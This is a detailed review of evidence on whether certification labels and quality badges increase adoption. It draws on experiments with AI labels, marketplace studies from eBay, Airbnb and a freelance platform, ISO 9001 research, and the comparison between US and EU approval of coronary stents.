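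The label also lowered intention to use the other system, from 3.32 to 3.03. Averaged over both systems, intention was 3.54 in the group that saw a label and 3.36 in the group that did not, so the loss on the unlabelled system offset nearly half of the gain on the labelled one. A study that measured only the labelled system would therefore have overstated the effect on total use. The two systems did different jobs, and the shift might be larger between direct rivals. The researchers explicitly described every unlabelled system as not having received a label. Real products rarely advertise that they are uncertified, so both the gain and the loss could be smaller outside the laboratory.

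Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, had earlier found a gain of similar size. They tested the Digital Trust Label, the Swiss consumer mark that Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated as a strong market signal. In a representative sample of 302 Swiss residents, each person picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning. Participants rated their trust in each system and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated the same systems again as if they had the label. Willingness to use rose from 52.9 to 61.3 for the high-stakes uses and from 71.5 to 76.2 for the low-stakes ones. Trust rose by 9.1 and 6.6 points, respectively.

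This design probably exaggerates the effect. No control group rated the systems twice without seeing a label, and people who have just answered questions about a label can guess how the researchers expect their ratings to change. The larger gain for high-stakes uses is also uncertain. The low-stakes ratings started higher and had less room to rise, and de Almeida and colleagues found no such difference with a larger sample and separate groups.

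### A certificate for a robo-adviser

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked for a sum of money as well as a rating. They had 520 people in Germany imagine that they had inherited €100,000 (the abstract's €10,000 is a slip) and decide how much of it to let an adviser at an online bank invest. One group got a human adviser. The other three got an AI adviser called FinBot, which came with one of the following:

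- no information about its quality
- a certificate from the TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars
- a formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that it would respect each client's risk preferences and goals

On average, people entrusted €51,673 to the uncertified FinBot, €54,454 to the certified one and €56,020 to the verified one. The medians were €50,000, €50,000 and €65,000. None of the differences between the AI advisers was statistically significant, but people entrusted significantly more to the human adviser than to the AI advisers taken together. Trust averaged 3.06 out of 5 for the certified FinBot and 3.16 for the uncertified one, and this difference was not significant either. Quality assurance had a clear effect only on how well people felt they understood the adviser, mainly when the adviser was verified.

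The certificate may still have affected investment, because the answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about €31,000, and each group had only about 130 people. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere between a fall of about €5,000 and a rise of about €10,000. If a share of an inheritance is at all comparable to a rating, that range rules out an effect as large as the biggest ones de Almeida and colleagues found.

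The researchers then told participants that five years had passed, and that their adviser had either gained 10 per cent a year or lost 3 per cent a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, even though the researchers had said that market conditions were partly responsible. People responded far more to this one run than to a proof that the adviser respects clients' preferences, although a single run is weak evidence about an adviser's quality and the proof is much stronger evidence about the property it covers.

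*Certified But Imperfect* seems to have found a similar pattern in an experiment where 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. This account is second-hand, from a consultancy's online summary (OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*), so it deserves less weight than the other results. Before using the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, the certificate had no direct effect on either, and the system's reliability mattered most. When a certified system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, which reduced their trust. Even so, people with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified.

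If this pattern holds, a certificate can help persuade someone to try an AI system, but whether they keep using it depends on how well it performs. When failures are frequent and easy to see, users can find out that a certificate is misleading. Experience would do little to correct a misleading certificate about failures that are rare or harm somebody else, because the user may never see them.

### Which issuers people accept

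In a preregistered online experiment, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but that trust did increase among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Trust in the issuer may make a seal effective, or people who trust institutions may be more willing to trust AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to assign issuers to participants at random.

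A well-known certifier is apparently not enough to make people trust an AI system more. The TÜV is about as well known as a certifier can be in Germany, but its certificate had no detectable effect on trust in FinBot.

People also have views on who should certify AI. *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2024) found signs that consumers approve more of non-profit certifiers than of for-profit ones. The 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed before their survey stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they certify, and one suggested that an NGO should award the label. However, the supplier usually pays the certifier, which creates such a tie.

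Distrust of an issuer can spread to the company that displays its seal. *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 757 Americans and a fictional cloud-storage service that did not involve AI. All participants saw the same invented security seal on the service's website. Four groups then each read a different version of a news article, which described the seal as reliable or unreliable and its issuer as credible or not. A control group read no article.

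Doubts about the seal and its issuer made people more sceptical. Sceptical participants felt less protected and mistrusted the storage company more, partly because they inferred that it was using the seal to manipulate them. Every participant saw a seal, so the experiment does not show that a doubtful seal is worse than none. However, Lins and colleagues cite a survey in which some consumers trusted a website less when it displayed a seal. The reputation of a supplier that buys a certificate therefore depends partly on the certifier's, and a later scandal at the certifier could damage it.

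### Choosing between good and bad systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) came closest to simulating a market. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin lesion was cancerous, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For every decision, they could answer on their own or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned £0.10 for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they had been right.

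Good systems gave the correct answer 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 per cent of the time. They replaced the pool of systems after every decision so that nobody could find one good system and keep using it.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems in the pool were bad, and participants had to work out how many. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score for each system, which the researchers call partial disclosure. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in testing despite poor training data. Under full disclosure, participants also saw the quality of the data, so they could identify a good system with certainty. The researchers tried full disclosure only in the market with nine bad systems.

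This experiment tested disclosure without a certifier. Nobody charged for the scores, and no supplier could bribe or mislead the body that produced them. But a high score resembles a certificate from a test that passes every good system and a third of the bad ones, so the results suggest how people might use a certificate whose error rate they knew.

The table shows how often a delegated decision would be correct in each market, and what participants did. The share of decisions delegated pools participants who saw only names with those who also saw scores.

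| Bad systems out of ten | Random system correct | Random high-scoring system correct | Decisions delegated | Extra correct answers per ten when scores were visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time on their own should always delegate when three systems are bad. When six are bad, they should delegate only if the scores are visible, and when nine are bad, they should never delegate without full disclosure. Participants adjusted in the right direction but by much too little. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few, underestimated it when there were many, and improved little over the 30 rounds.

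The scores did help people choose. They cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a bad system by about 91 per cent in the market with three bad systems, 60 per cent with six and 55 per cent with nine. People also gave clearly more correct answers in the markets with three and six bad systems.

But the scores did not detectably change how often people delegated. The market with six bad systems is the most telling case, because there people could expect to lose by delegating without the scores and to gain by delegating with them. Certification is supposed to bring careful buyers into a market for lemons in this way. Participants who saw the scores picked better systems, but they delegated about as often as those who did not.

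With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real change. In the market with three bad systems, the best estimate is that the scores raised the odds of delegating by nearly 80 per cent, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The other two estimates were slightly negative.

Full disclosure did increase use. In the market with nine bad systems, people with full information delegated 57.7 per cent of decisions, compared with about a third in the other groups. They also gave about three more correct answers in ten than people who saw only names. This supports the claim that information can speed adoption, at least where most systems are bad and the information is complete. A typical certificate covers only some properties of a system, so it is closer to partial disclosure.

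Even with full disclosure, when people could see that a system was right 90 per cent of the time, they turned it down in about 42 per cent of their decisions. As a result, each person missed out on about five correct answers out of 30, on average. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but did not test these explanations. A better certificate might reduce the distrust, but it would do little to persuade someone who prefers to decide alone.

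### More trust and better-placed trust

Experiments with fictional systems such as MyJob cannot show whether a label leads people to trust the right systems. MyJob has no error rate, so a person who trusts it more after seeing a label is neither right nor wrong. Researchers need systems of known quality to test this.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell who was lying, with advice from an AI system. People who got bad advice without knowing its quality did worse than they would have done on their own. When the researchers revealed how poor the system was, people's performance recovered. A good system helped whether or not people knew it was good. Disclosure therefore helped only by leading people to rely less on a bad system, and a measure of adoption would have counted that benefit as a loss.

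In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020, Irlenbusch (2026) reports that people may neglect AI that would help them because it is opaque or because they distrust the institution behind it. They may also rely too much on systems that work badly. An accurate certificate could in principle correct both errors.

In the market with nine bad systems, a system with a high score was right only about a third of the time, so anyone who delegated to it because of the score did worse than by answering alone. The score accurately recorded test performance but left out the weakness that mattered. Buyers would face the same problem with a certificate that thoroughly covered data protection but not the quality of the system's answers.

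The Digital Trust Label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction, but some of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed complained that it gave no measure of the AI's accuracy. Some feared that a label without one could lead to blind trust. Only 2 of the 12 interviewees had understood "fair user interaction" as the label's designers intended. In the survey, 81 per cent of respondents preferred an AI system with the label, but only 55 per cent thought it addressed their concerns about AI.

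Most of these experiments also tested only a mark of approval, which can lower trust only in products that lack it. Pfeuffer (2026), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, proposes graded labels for data security and privacy, meant to prompt distrust where it is warranted. A bad grade might slow a product's adoption but still leave users better off.

### Why the results differ

To make the results easier to compare, the table gives each label's effect on intended use, or on the sum invested, as a share of the range of possible answers.

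| System and sample | Type of label | Gain as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| MyJob, 128 people | simple | 18% |
| MyJob, 232 people | simple | 37% |
| MyJob, 232 people | detailed | 41% |
| Four fictional systems, 846 people in Britain | detailed | 11% |
| High-stakes uses, 302 people in Switzerland | Digital Trust Label | 8% |
| Low-stakes uses, 302 people in Switzerland | Digital Trust Label | 5% |
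| FinBot, 259 people in Germany | TÜV certificate | 3% (not significant) |
| FinBot, 262 people in Germany | formal verification | 4% (not significant) |

The large effects come from the two small samples recruited through social media. The two samples chosen to resemble a national population showed gains of 5 to 11 per cent, and the uncertainty range of the FinBot results includes gains of that size. The results therefore differ less than the studies' conclusions suggest. Most are consistent with a modest positive effect on intentions, of less than a tenth of the scale.

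The wording of the labels probably explains part of the remaining difference. In the British experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told theirs that the TÜV had checked FinBot's standards and processes, but that this did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly. The second wording describes most certificates for management procedures more accurately. If honest wording removes most of the effect, certificates may raise adoption mainly when people overestimate what the certificates cover. Nobody has tested this directly by showing people the same certificate with and without the warning.

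People judging FinBot also had more information than those judging MyJob. They saw a bank's website, went through a simulated consultation and looked at a proposed portfolio. Those judging MyJob had only a short description and, in some groups, a label, so the label was bound to stand out. The FinBot setting is more realistic in this respect, because real buyers also have prices, brands, reviews and free trials to consider.

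The effect of a seal may also depend on how much people already trust the supplier. Tausch and colleagues cite research by Martin Adam and colleagues, who found that a seal raises trust in a doubtful website but adds nothing once the site seems trustworthy enough. If the same is true of AI, a certificate would help unknown suppliers most and the largest developers very little. That would support the view that certificates are signals that help careful small firms, provided those firms can afford them.

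### From intentions to purchases

*Certified But Imperfect* measured how far people relied on an AI system's advice while working with it. The experiments that asked whether people would adopt a system used imaginary systems or imaginary money, and their results are hard to convert into numbers of users. A rise in willingness to use from 53 to 61 on a 100-point scale might bring many new users or none, depending on how many people were close to a decision. The hiring scenario has a further problem, because employers, rather than applicants, usually choose the screening software.

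The participants were also consumers, while many of the customers advocates of certification have in mind are companies and public bodies. A hospital's purchasing department can read the audit report behind a seal and ask the supplier about its gaps. It may also need the certificate for its own records, whatever its staff think of the product. Brundage and colleagues argue that one credible audit saves many customers from repeating the same checks. Their argument applies mainly to buyers of this kind, and none of these experiments tested it. Erlei and colleagues found that people who knew more about a task delegated less, so results from the general public may not apply to experts.

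Most of the seals were invented or newly applied to AI, and participants saw them once. A real seal could become more persuasive as people learn to recognise it, or less so if a certified product fails in public. The interviewees in Switzerland worried that there would be too many competing labels for people to tell apart, as had already happened with organic food.

The certificates in these experiments were also free. Participants did not pay more or wait longer for a certified system, and no supplier withdrew a product because it could not afford the test. The experiments can therefore estimate how much a seal increases demand, but not how much the cost of certification reduces supply.

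## Field studies of whether certificates raise sales

Online marketplaces record what people buy and whether the seller had a badge at the time. Researchers have used these records to measure effects that experiments with imaginary AI systems could not, though none of their studies is about AI. The badges usually raise their holders' sales, often by several per cent, and help most when buyers know little about the seller. It is much less clear whether they increase total purchases.

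### The top-rated seller badge on eBay

*Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2014) studies a badge that eBay introduced on its British site in September 2009. To earn it, a business needed at least 100 sales or £2,000 of revenue in the past year, 98 per cent positive feedback and very few bad ratings. Buyers could see only a seller's average ratings, while eBay could count the individual bad ones, so the badge gave buyers new information. However, eBay is not a fully independent certifier, because it earns fees on its sellers' sales.

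Elfenbein and colleagues estimated the effect of an eBay badge by comparing the same seller's listings with and without it. Sellers with badges probably give better service than sellers without them, so comparing different sellers would have mixed the effect of the badge with the effect of good service. eBay reassessed sellers on the 20th of each month and updated their open listings immediately, so a shop might offer the same kettle at the same price without a badge one week and with one the next. The researchers collected 16.3 million repeated listings from nearly 23,000 sellers and based their main estimates on those whose price stayed the same. They found a similar effect when they looked only at listings that ended within ten days of a change in status, so gradual improvements in service are an unlikely explanation.

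About 27 per cent of listings without a badge ended in a sale. The badge raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about 8 per cent. Part of the gain came from ranking higher in search results. After adjusting for how often buyers saw each listing, the researchers put the effect at 7 per cent. They also estimated that buyers would pay nearly 7 per cent more for the same item from a seller with a badge, or £0.89 for a typical item.

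The badge was most valuable where few other sellers had one. In product categories where 31 per cent of listings had a badge, its effect was a third smaller than in those where 14 per cent did. Elfenbein and colleagues suggest that buyers see a shortage of badges as a sign that purchases in that category often go wrong, and so become warier of sellers without one.

The badge also had almost twice as large an effect in a category with many small sellers as in one where a few sellers had most of the listings. When many sellers offer similar things, a small advantage in trust can win a larger share of customers.

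Sellers with little feedback from earlier customers gained about 45 per cent more from the badge than sellers with a lot of it. Feedback and badges are partial substitutes, since buyers can use either to judge whether a seller is reliable. Elfenbein and colleagues cite a similar result from childcare, where certification did little to raise demand if providers already supplied other information about quality.

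### Seals from outside companies

Trust seals that companies sell to online shops are closer to third-party certification than a marketplace's own badge is. In *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing*, Özpolat, Gao and colleagues (2013) analysed data from 9,098 shopping sessions in a randomised experiment by a large seal provider. They found that the seal made shoppers more likely to complete a purchase.

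*Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015) used a larger set of these experiments, covering more than 250,000 transactions at 493 retailers. Seals helped small retailers more than large ones and influenced new shoppers more than experienced ones. Displaying more than two seals could reduce purchases. A seal provider ran the experiments and supplied the data, so an independent replication would be useful. The experiments also do not show whether the shops deserved their seals, which is a concern given the poor record of TRUSTe's privacy seal.

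Certification may also help sellers whom buyers distrust unfairly. Alyakoob and Rahman (2025) compared Airbnb hosts just above and just below the threshold for "Superhost" status. Black hosts gained 1.5 times as much from the status as other hosts.

### New purchases or competitors' customers

A badge holder's extra customers may have come from its competitors. Elfenbein and colleagues tested this by following sellers whose own badge status stayed the same while competitors gained badges. When the share of listings with a badge rose by ten percentage points, sellers without a badge became 0.4 percentage points less likely to make a sale. The drop was nearly twice as large for sellers who already had one.

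Taken literally, these estimates imply that the losses are larger than the gains. If 10 out of 100 listings gain a badge and each becomes 2.2 percentage points more likely to sell, those 10 make 0.22 more sales on average. The other 90 each become at least 0.4 points less likely to sell, which adds up to at least 0.36 lost sales. This calculation is too rough to show that the badge reduced total sales, because the share of listings with badges did not vary at random and the two estimates come from different sets of listings. But it suggests that many of the extra sales would otherwise have gone to competing listings.

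Airbnb Plus, launched in 2018, required hosts to pay a $149 application fee and pass a 100-point inspection of the property (Kim, 2021, *Role of Reputation Mechanisms for Quality Assurance in a Sharing Economy Platform*). Airbnb introduced the programme in different cities at different times. *Economic Impacts of Platform-Endorsed Quality Certification* (Dewan, Kim and Nian, 2023) used this staggered rollout to compare certified properties with similar uncertified ones, and found that certification raised a property's weekly booking rate by about 6.8 per cent. It also found some evidence that nearby uncertified properties temporarily lost bookings.

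Dewan and colleagues also estimated the effect on Airbnb as a whole, and found that its annual revenue in American cities rose by about $37,500 in the average two-kilometre zone that contained a certified property. Kim's earlier version of the study put the gain at over $80,000, so its size is uncertain. Kim expected hotels to be a more valuable source of customers for Airbnb than its own uncertified listings. Some of the gain may therefore have come from travellers who would otherwise have stayed in hotels, which would raise Airbnb's revenue without increasing the total number of trips.

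*When Certification Backfires* reports a less favourable result from the same programme. Uncertified listings in Los Angeles, where Airbnb Plus was available, lost revenue compared with listings in San Diego, where it was not. The loss was smaller for listings that were harder to replace with something outside Airbnb, so some guests may have left the platform. With only two cities, it is hard to rule out that some other change in Los Angeles caused the loss.

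The best evidence that a badge can enlarge a market comes from an experiment on a large freelance platform. For 27 days, the platform randomly assigned 598,772 users to search results with or without a quality badge. An algorithm gave the badge to about 1.2 per cent of services, based on their prices, ratings and completed orders. *One Badge, Many Winners* (Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht) reports that showing the badge raised orders for badged services by 40.6 per cent and total orders by 3.1 per cent.

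Two-thirds of the additional orders went to services without a badge. Services displayed right next to a badged one lost orders, but those further away gained. Users who had seen a badge in one category also bought more in categories where they had seen none. Bairathi and colleagues conclude that the badge improved users' opinion of the whole platform.

People bought more of the unbadged services even though those services had not improved. If the same happens with AI, certifying a few sound systems might increase the use of systems that nobody had examined, or even of systems that had failed an examination. In de Almeida and colleagues' experiment, a label made people less willing to use the unlabelled system, but the researchers had pointed out that it had no label. On the freelance platform, almost every service lacked a badge. The absence of a certificate may count against a supplier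 only once certificates are common or buyers have some other reason to notice that one is missing.

| Study | Sales it covers | Can it detect a larger market? |
|---|---|---|
| Elfenbein and colleagues | Badged sellers and competitors in the same category | Only indirectly |
| Özpolat and colleagues | Shoppers already visiting a retailer's website | No, because they might have bought elsewhere |
| Dewan and colleagues | Airbnb properties in the same area | On Airbnb, but not for all accommodation |
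| Bairathi and colleagues | Users' orders across one freelance platform | On that platform, but not across all freelance work |

Even the freelance experiment could not show whether users would otherwise have ordered from another website, or a month later.

### When sellers aim for the threshold

Badges also change how sellers behave. In February 2016, eBay's American site stopped basing its badge mainly on buyers' reports, which could penalise a seller for a courier's mistake. It began counting cancellations, unresolved complaints and deliveries that tracking data showed were late. Sifat and Alam explained in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (American Marketing Association, April 2026) that sellers learned where the new threshold was and adjusted their effort to stay just above it.

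*Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) reports an earlier version of the research that Sifat and Alam describe. Sellers whose late-delivery rate was slightly too high for the badge improved relative to those who already qualified. Some of the best sellers became less careful, because the badge did not reward them for exceeding the standard.

The new rules also seem to have concentrated sales. In categories where buyers had tended to complain more, a standard index of market concentration rose by about 8 per cent relative to other categories. Total sales did not differ detectably between the two kinds of category. Small sellers' share of revenue hardly changed, so the evidence of a shift to large sellers is mixed. Hui and colleagues had no unaffected sellers to compare against, so they could not measure the effect of the new rules on eBay's total sales.

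Large sellers had more reason to pursue the badge. eBay assessed a seller's whole business and required at least 100 sales in a year, and the badge could help on every order, so sellers with more orders stood to gain more. The researchers told Sifat and Alam that certifying individual listings would give small sellers a better chance. The AI equivalent would be to certify individual products. A certificate for a company's procedures probably favours companies that already have a compliance department.

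A stricter standard can also change who enters the market. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Hui said that raising eBay's requirements for a badge attracted more new sellers of both very high and very low quality. One likely reason is that some fairly good sellers lost their badges. This raised the average quality of sellers without badges, and because buyers could not tell them apart, a low-quality newcomer looked better.

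### Purchases between firms

Companies and public bodies buy many AI systems, and their purchasing departments behave differently from shoppers. The best-studied certificate in such markets is ISO 9001, from the ISO 9000 family of quality management standards. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers an organisation's procedures.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters' sales, employment and pay grew faster.

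These companies may have grown because they used the certificate to win customers, because adopting the standard made them more efficient, or because they were better run to begin with. Ann Terlaak and Andrew King tried to separate the first two explanations in a 2006 study of American factories. They found that certified factories grew faster and that operational improvements did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers, as one would expect if the certificate worked as a signal.

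Neither study assigned certificates at random. Gavin Dick, of Kent Business School, reviewed the research on ISO 9001 to separate the effects of certification from other causes. He concluded that lower waste was the benefit that could safely be attributed to certification. The growth figures are therefore weaker evidence than the eBay results, even though the buyers in these studies are more like the corporate customers for AI.

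When buyers require a certificate rather than being persuaded by it, certified suppliers can sell more without any rise in total spending on AI. Suppose a hospital group spends £1 million a year on AI tools, split equally among five suppliers, and then decides to buy only from certified ones. If two suppliers have the certificate and share the spending equally, each now sells £500,000 instead of £200,000, a rise of 150 per cent. A study that compared certified and uncertified suppliers at this point would find a large benefit, although the hospital group is spending the same amount. If the other three suppliers later obtain the certificate, all five may return to £200,000, with the added cost of certification.

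A required certificate can enlarge the market. If a hospital's security staff would block any uncertified tool, the hospital cannot buy a tool until a supplier is certified. A second certified supplier mostly competes with the first. The effect of a required certificate on adoption therefore depends on what buyers would do if no supplier had one, which company growth figures do not show.

This is probably the most useful way to think about SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. There seems to be no strong evidence of how either affects total software purchases. Researchers could look for purchases that companies abandoned because no supplier met their security requirements, and check whether those companies bought the software once a supplier did.

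### A well-known developer and an unknown one

The evidence from eBay and online seals suggests that a certificate would raise an unknown AI developer's sales by a larger percentage than a famous one's. Quality Digest's *Exploring the Value of Independent Third-Party Certification* (2012) likewise reports that smaller companies got more sales growth from ISO 9001, although a certifier wrote the article.

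But the famous developer may still find certification more profitable. Suppose a certificate costs £50,000 a year and half of any additional revenue is profit. If it raises an unknown developer's sales by 10 per cent, from £500,000 to £550,000, the extra profit is £25,000, which doesn't cover the cost of the certificate. If it raises a famous developer's sales by only 2 per cent, from £500 million to £510 million, the extra profit is £5 million. The unknown developer would need £1 million of existing sales to break even.

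Cost was a much smaller obstacle in the marketplace studies. eBay gave badge holders a discount on its fees, and the application fee for Airbnb Plus was less than the average price of one night in a certified property. The eBay results are weak evidence about complete newcomers, because a seller needed a sales record to qualify for the badge. A developer with no customers could qualify for an AI certificate based on product tests, if it could pay for them.

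A large developer also has other ways to reassure customers, such as promising to compensate them if the system fails. Elfenbein and colleagues cite research showing that eBay's American badge became less effective after the company introduced a buyer protection programme. A large developer may therefore want a certificate mainly to stay eligible for contracts that require one. An unknown developer has more to gain from being certified early, before competitors have the same certificate and customers treat it as a minimum requirement.

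## Medical devices: approval before sale as a natural experiment

An eBay seller can trade without a badge, but a heart implant cannot be sold until it passes review. Medical devices are the best-studied case of compulsory approval before sale because, from the 1990s, the United States and the European Union applied different tests to the same products. A device could go on sale in Germany while its maker was still running the trials that American regulators required.

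In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a government agency, reviews the riskiest devices (Class III). Makers must show that these are safe and effective, usually with large randomised trials. Under the EU's 1993 rules, makers chose among dozens of notified bodies, private organisations that national governments authorise to assess products before sale. The notified body checked that a device was safe and performed as intended, which a maker could usually show with smaller and cheaper trials.

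The American and European systems differed mostly for political reasons. Congress acted in 1976 after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured several thousand women. European governments had just finished a long and frustrating effort to harmonise their food and drug rules, and wanted to avoid more bureaucracy. These reasons had little to do with demand for particular devices, so researchers can treat the difference as close to an experiment.

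### The same stents under two systems

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) studies coronary stents, small mesh tubes that doctors insert into narrowed heart arteries. Its data cover monthly prices and quantities from 2004 to 2013 for 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
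| Stents on the market, monthly average | 11 | 39 |
| Stents in use at an average hospital | 5 | 8 |
| Manufacturers | 4 | 21 |
| Products with a published trial before launch | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median total length of those trials | 28 months | 19 months |

Eighty-one per cent of the products sold in Europe never reached the United States. The rest arrived 10 months later on average, or 17 months later for drug-eluting stents, the more advanced kind that releases a drug to limit scarring.

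Both systems required evidence of basic safety, so the comparison shows the value of extra evidence about a stent's performance, but not what would happen if nobody checked safety.

Earlier arguments about the US and European systems had relied on counts of failures. The Boston Consulting Group found no difference in recalls among devices sold in both regions. The FDA replied with 12 devices that Europe had approved and it had not. Four had caused significant harm to patients, and the FDA said the other eight would have failed its standard for effectiveness. But the FDA chose those 12 cases, and recalls are too rare to use for judging whether one stent works somewhat better than another.

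### How doctors' choices reveal learning

Grennan and Town could not observe what doctors believed, so they inferred it from which stents doctors used. They compared stents sold in Europe whose makers were also running trials for American approval with those whose makers were not. Researchers present interim trial results at conferences and in journals, so European cardiologists could learn from American trials long before the FDA reached a decision.

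If doctors were learning, the use of each stent should have become less volatile as they grew surer of its quality. Average use should also have risen, because doctors are wary of a product whose performance is uncertain. Both happened for the stents in American trials. Over two years, use of a typical one, measured as the number of patients who received it relative to the number who received no stent, rose about 2.7 times, and volatility fell by more than half. For the other stents, use rose about 1.6 times and volatility fell by about 15 per cent.

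The direct comparison between these groups is imprecise, and neither difference in trend is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The case for learning therefore depends on several further checks. Use of the same stents stayed flat in the United States, where they went on sale only after their trials were complete. There was no sign of learning for balloon catheters, which face similar rules in both regions. A stent called CoStar had promising early results, but its full trial showed it worked less well than existing stents, and its European market share collapsed.

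Grennan and Town also looked for a jump in European use of a stent when its American trial ended or the FDA approved it, and found none. Doctors apparently responded to the evidence as it came out, and approval had no detectable further effect. This suggests that publishing test results can influence adoption, but that certification may add little by itself. However, these doctors were specialists who followed the research closely, unlike most buyers of AI systems.

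European doctors learned almost nothing about the stents from using them. A cardiologist sees too few patients with any one stent to notice a modest difference in failure rates, and nobody systematically collected data linking each stent to patients' later outcomes.

### How long a trial is worth waiting for

Grennan and Town used these patterns to estimate how much each month of testing was worth. In their model, a doctor values a stent at its expected quality, minus an amount for its price and a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty is (ρ/2)σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the doctor's belief about the stent's quality and ρ measures dislike of risk. Testing reduces σ according to this formula, with their estimates filled in:

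1/σ² = 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.61T

The first number represents what doctors know about new stents in general, the second represents the evidence from European approval, and T is the number of months of further American-style trials. European approval was therefore worth nearly 12 months of American trials. Without any testing, σ is 0.31. European approval reduces it to 0.19, a year of further trials reduces it to 0.14, and a second year reduces it only to 0.12.

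They then estimated how many patients would receive a stent at each level of testing, out of all those who had the diagnostic scan that precedes the procedure:

| Testing before sale | Patients who receive a stent |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| European requirements | 24.0% |
| European requirements plus 12 months of trials | 27.9% |
| European requirements plus 24 months of trials | 29.7% |

Stent use would fall by about half without test information. This is probably the best support so far for the claim that independent checks can speed adoption, but it is an extrapolation, because nobody observed a stent market without tests. The calculation also holds prices and the range of products fixed, although longer trials delay products and keep some off the market.

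To include those costs, Grennan and Town modelled two extremes. In one, every firm still enters, but later. In the other, each month of trials costs a firm $1.6 million, and firms that do not expect to recover the cost stay out. If 12 extra months were required, 76 new stents would enter over the decade in the first case and 32 in the second. Yet the best length for the additional trials was almost the same, at 17 months in the first case and 16 in the second, because the first products to drop out were of lower quality on average. With trials of about that length, buyers' total benefit would have been 5 to 7 per cent higher than under the European rules, and total benefit including manufacturers' profits and trial costs would have been 4 to 6 per cent higher. American requirements were close to this optimum.

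These figures leave out what Europeans were already learning from American trials at no cost. When Grennan and Town included it, the best additional trial length fell to between 6 and 13 months, and the gain in total benefit fell to between 1 and 3 per cent. Europe's lighter system worked as well as it did partly because the United States had a stricter one. They estimated that Europe's total benefit from stents would have fallen by 6.4 per cent if the United States had relaxed its requirements to the European level.

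Better monitoring after sale could be worth more than longer trials. If doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, the additional trials would be unnecessary and total benefit would rise by 15 to 18 per cent. Patients would get new stents sooner, and doctors would still find out which ones worked. This gain is an upper limit, because keeping records costs money and doctors do not choose stents at random. If they give a new stent to their sickest patients, it will look worse than it is.

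### Fewer products, more use of each

Testing can reduce the number of products and still increase adoption if the products it removes had few users. Of the stent products sold in Europe, 81 per cent never reached the United States, and these accounted for only 23 per cent of the stents that European doctors used. The average product that did reach the United States was used in Europe about 14 times as often as the average one that did not.

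Grennan and Town also report that stenting was about as common in the United States as in Europe, even though American doctors had far fewer products to choose from. The two health systems differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that strict approval had no effect on total use. But it suggests that a market can lose most of its products without losing most of its users.

Suppose 40 AI tools have 4,000 customers between them. A testing requirement removes the 25 smallest tools, which have 20 customers each, and leaves 15 tools with 3,500 customers. If the test results raise use of the remaining tools by 16 per cent, the proportional increase Grennan and Town estimated for 12 extra months of stent trials, those tools will have 4,060 customers. This is slightly more than all 40 tools had before, even if none of the 500 displaced customers switches to another tool.

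The displaced customers may still lose something that these totals don't measure. Grennan and Town found that the value of Europe's stents grew by about 10 per cent over the decade through greater variety, since the average quality of new stents did not rise. Some stents served uncommon needs, such as narrowings where an artery divides. Makers of such products have fewer sales to cover the cost of a trial. The AI equivalent might be a tool for a minority language, whose users may have nothing comparable to switch to.

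### Why the first applicant waits longest

Approval burdens the first supplier of a new kind of device more than the next. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School examined 30 years of FDA decisions in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), and found that the first device of a new kind took 34 per cent longer to approve than the next entrant, or 7.2 months. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which describes an earlier version of the research, puts the delay at 16 to 21 per cent of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. Stern roughly estimated that the delay cost at least 7 per cent of the product's lifetime revenue.

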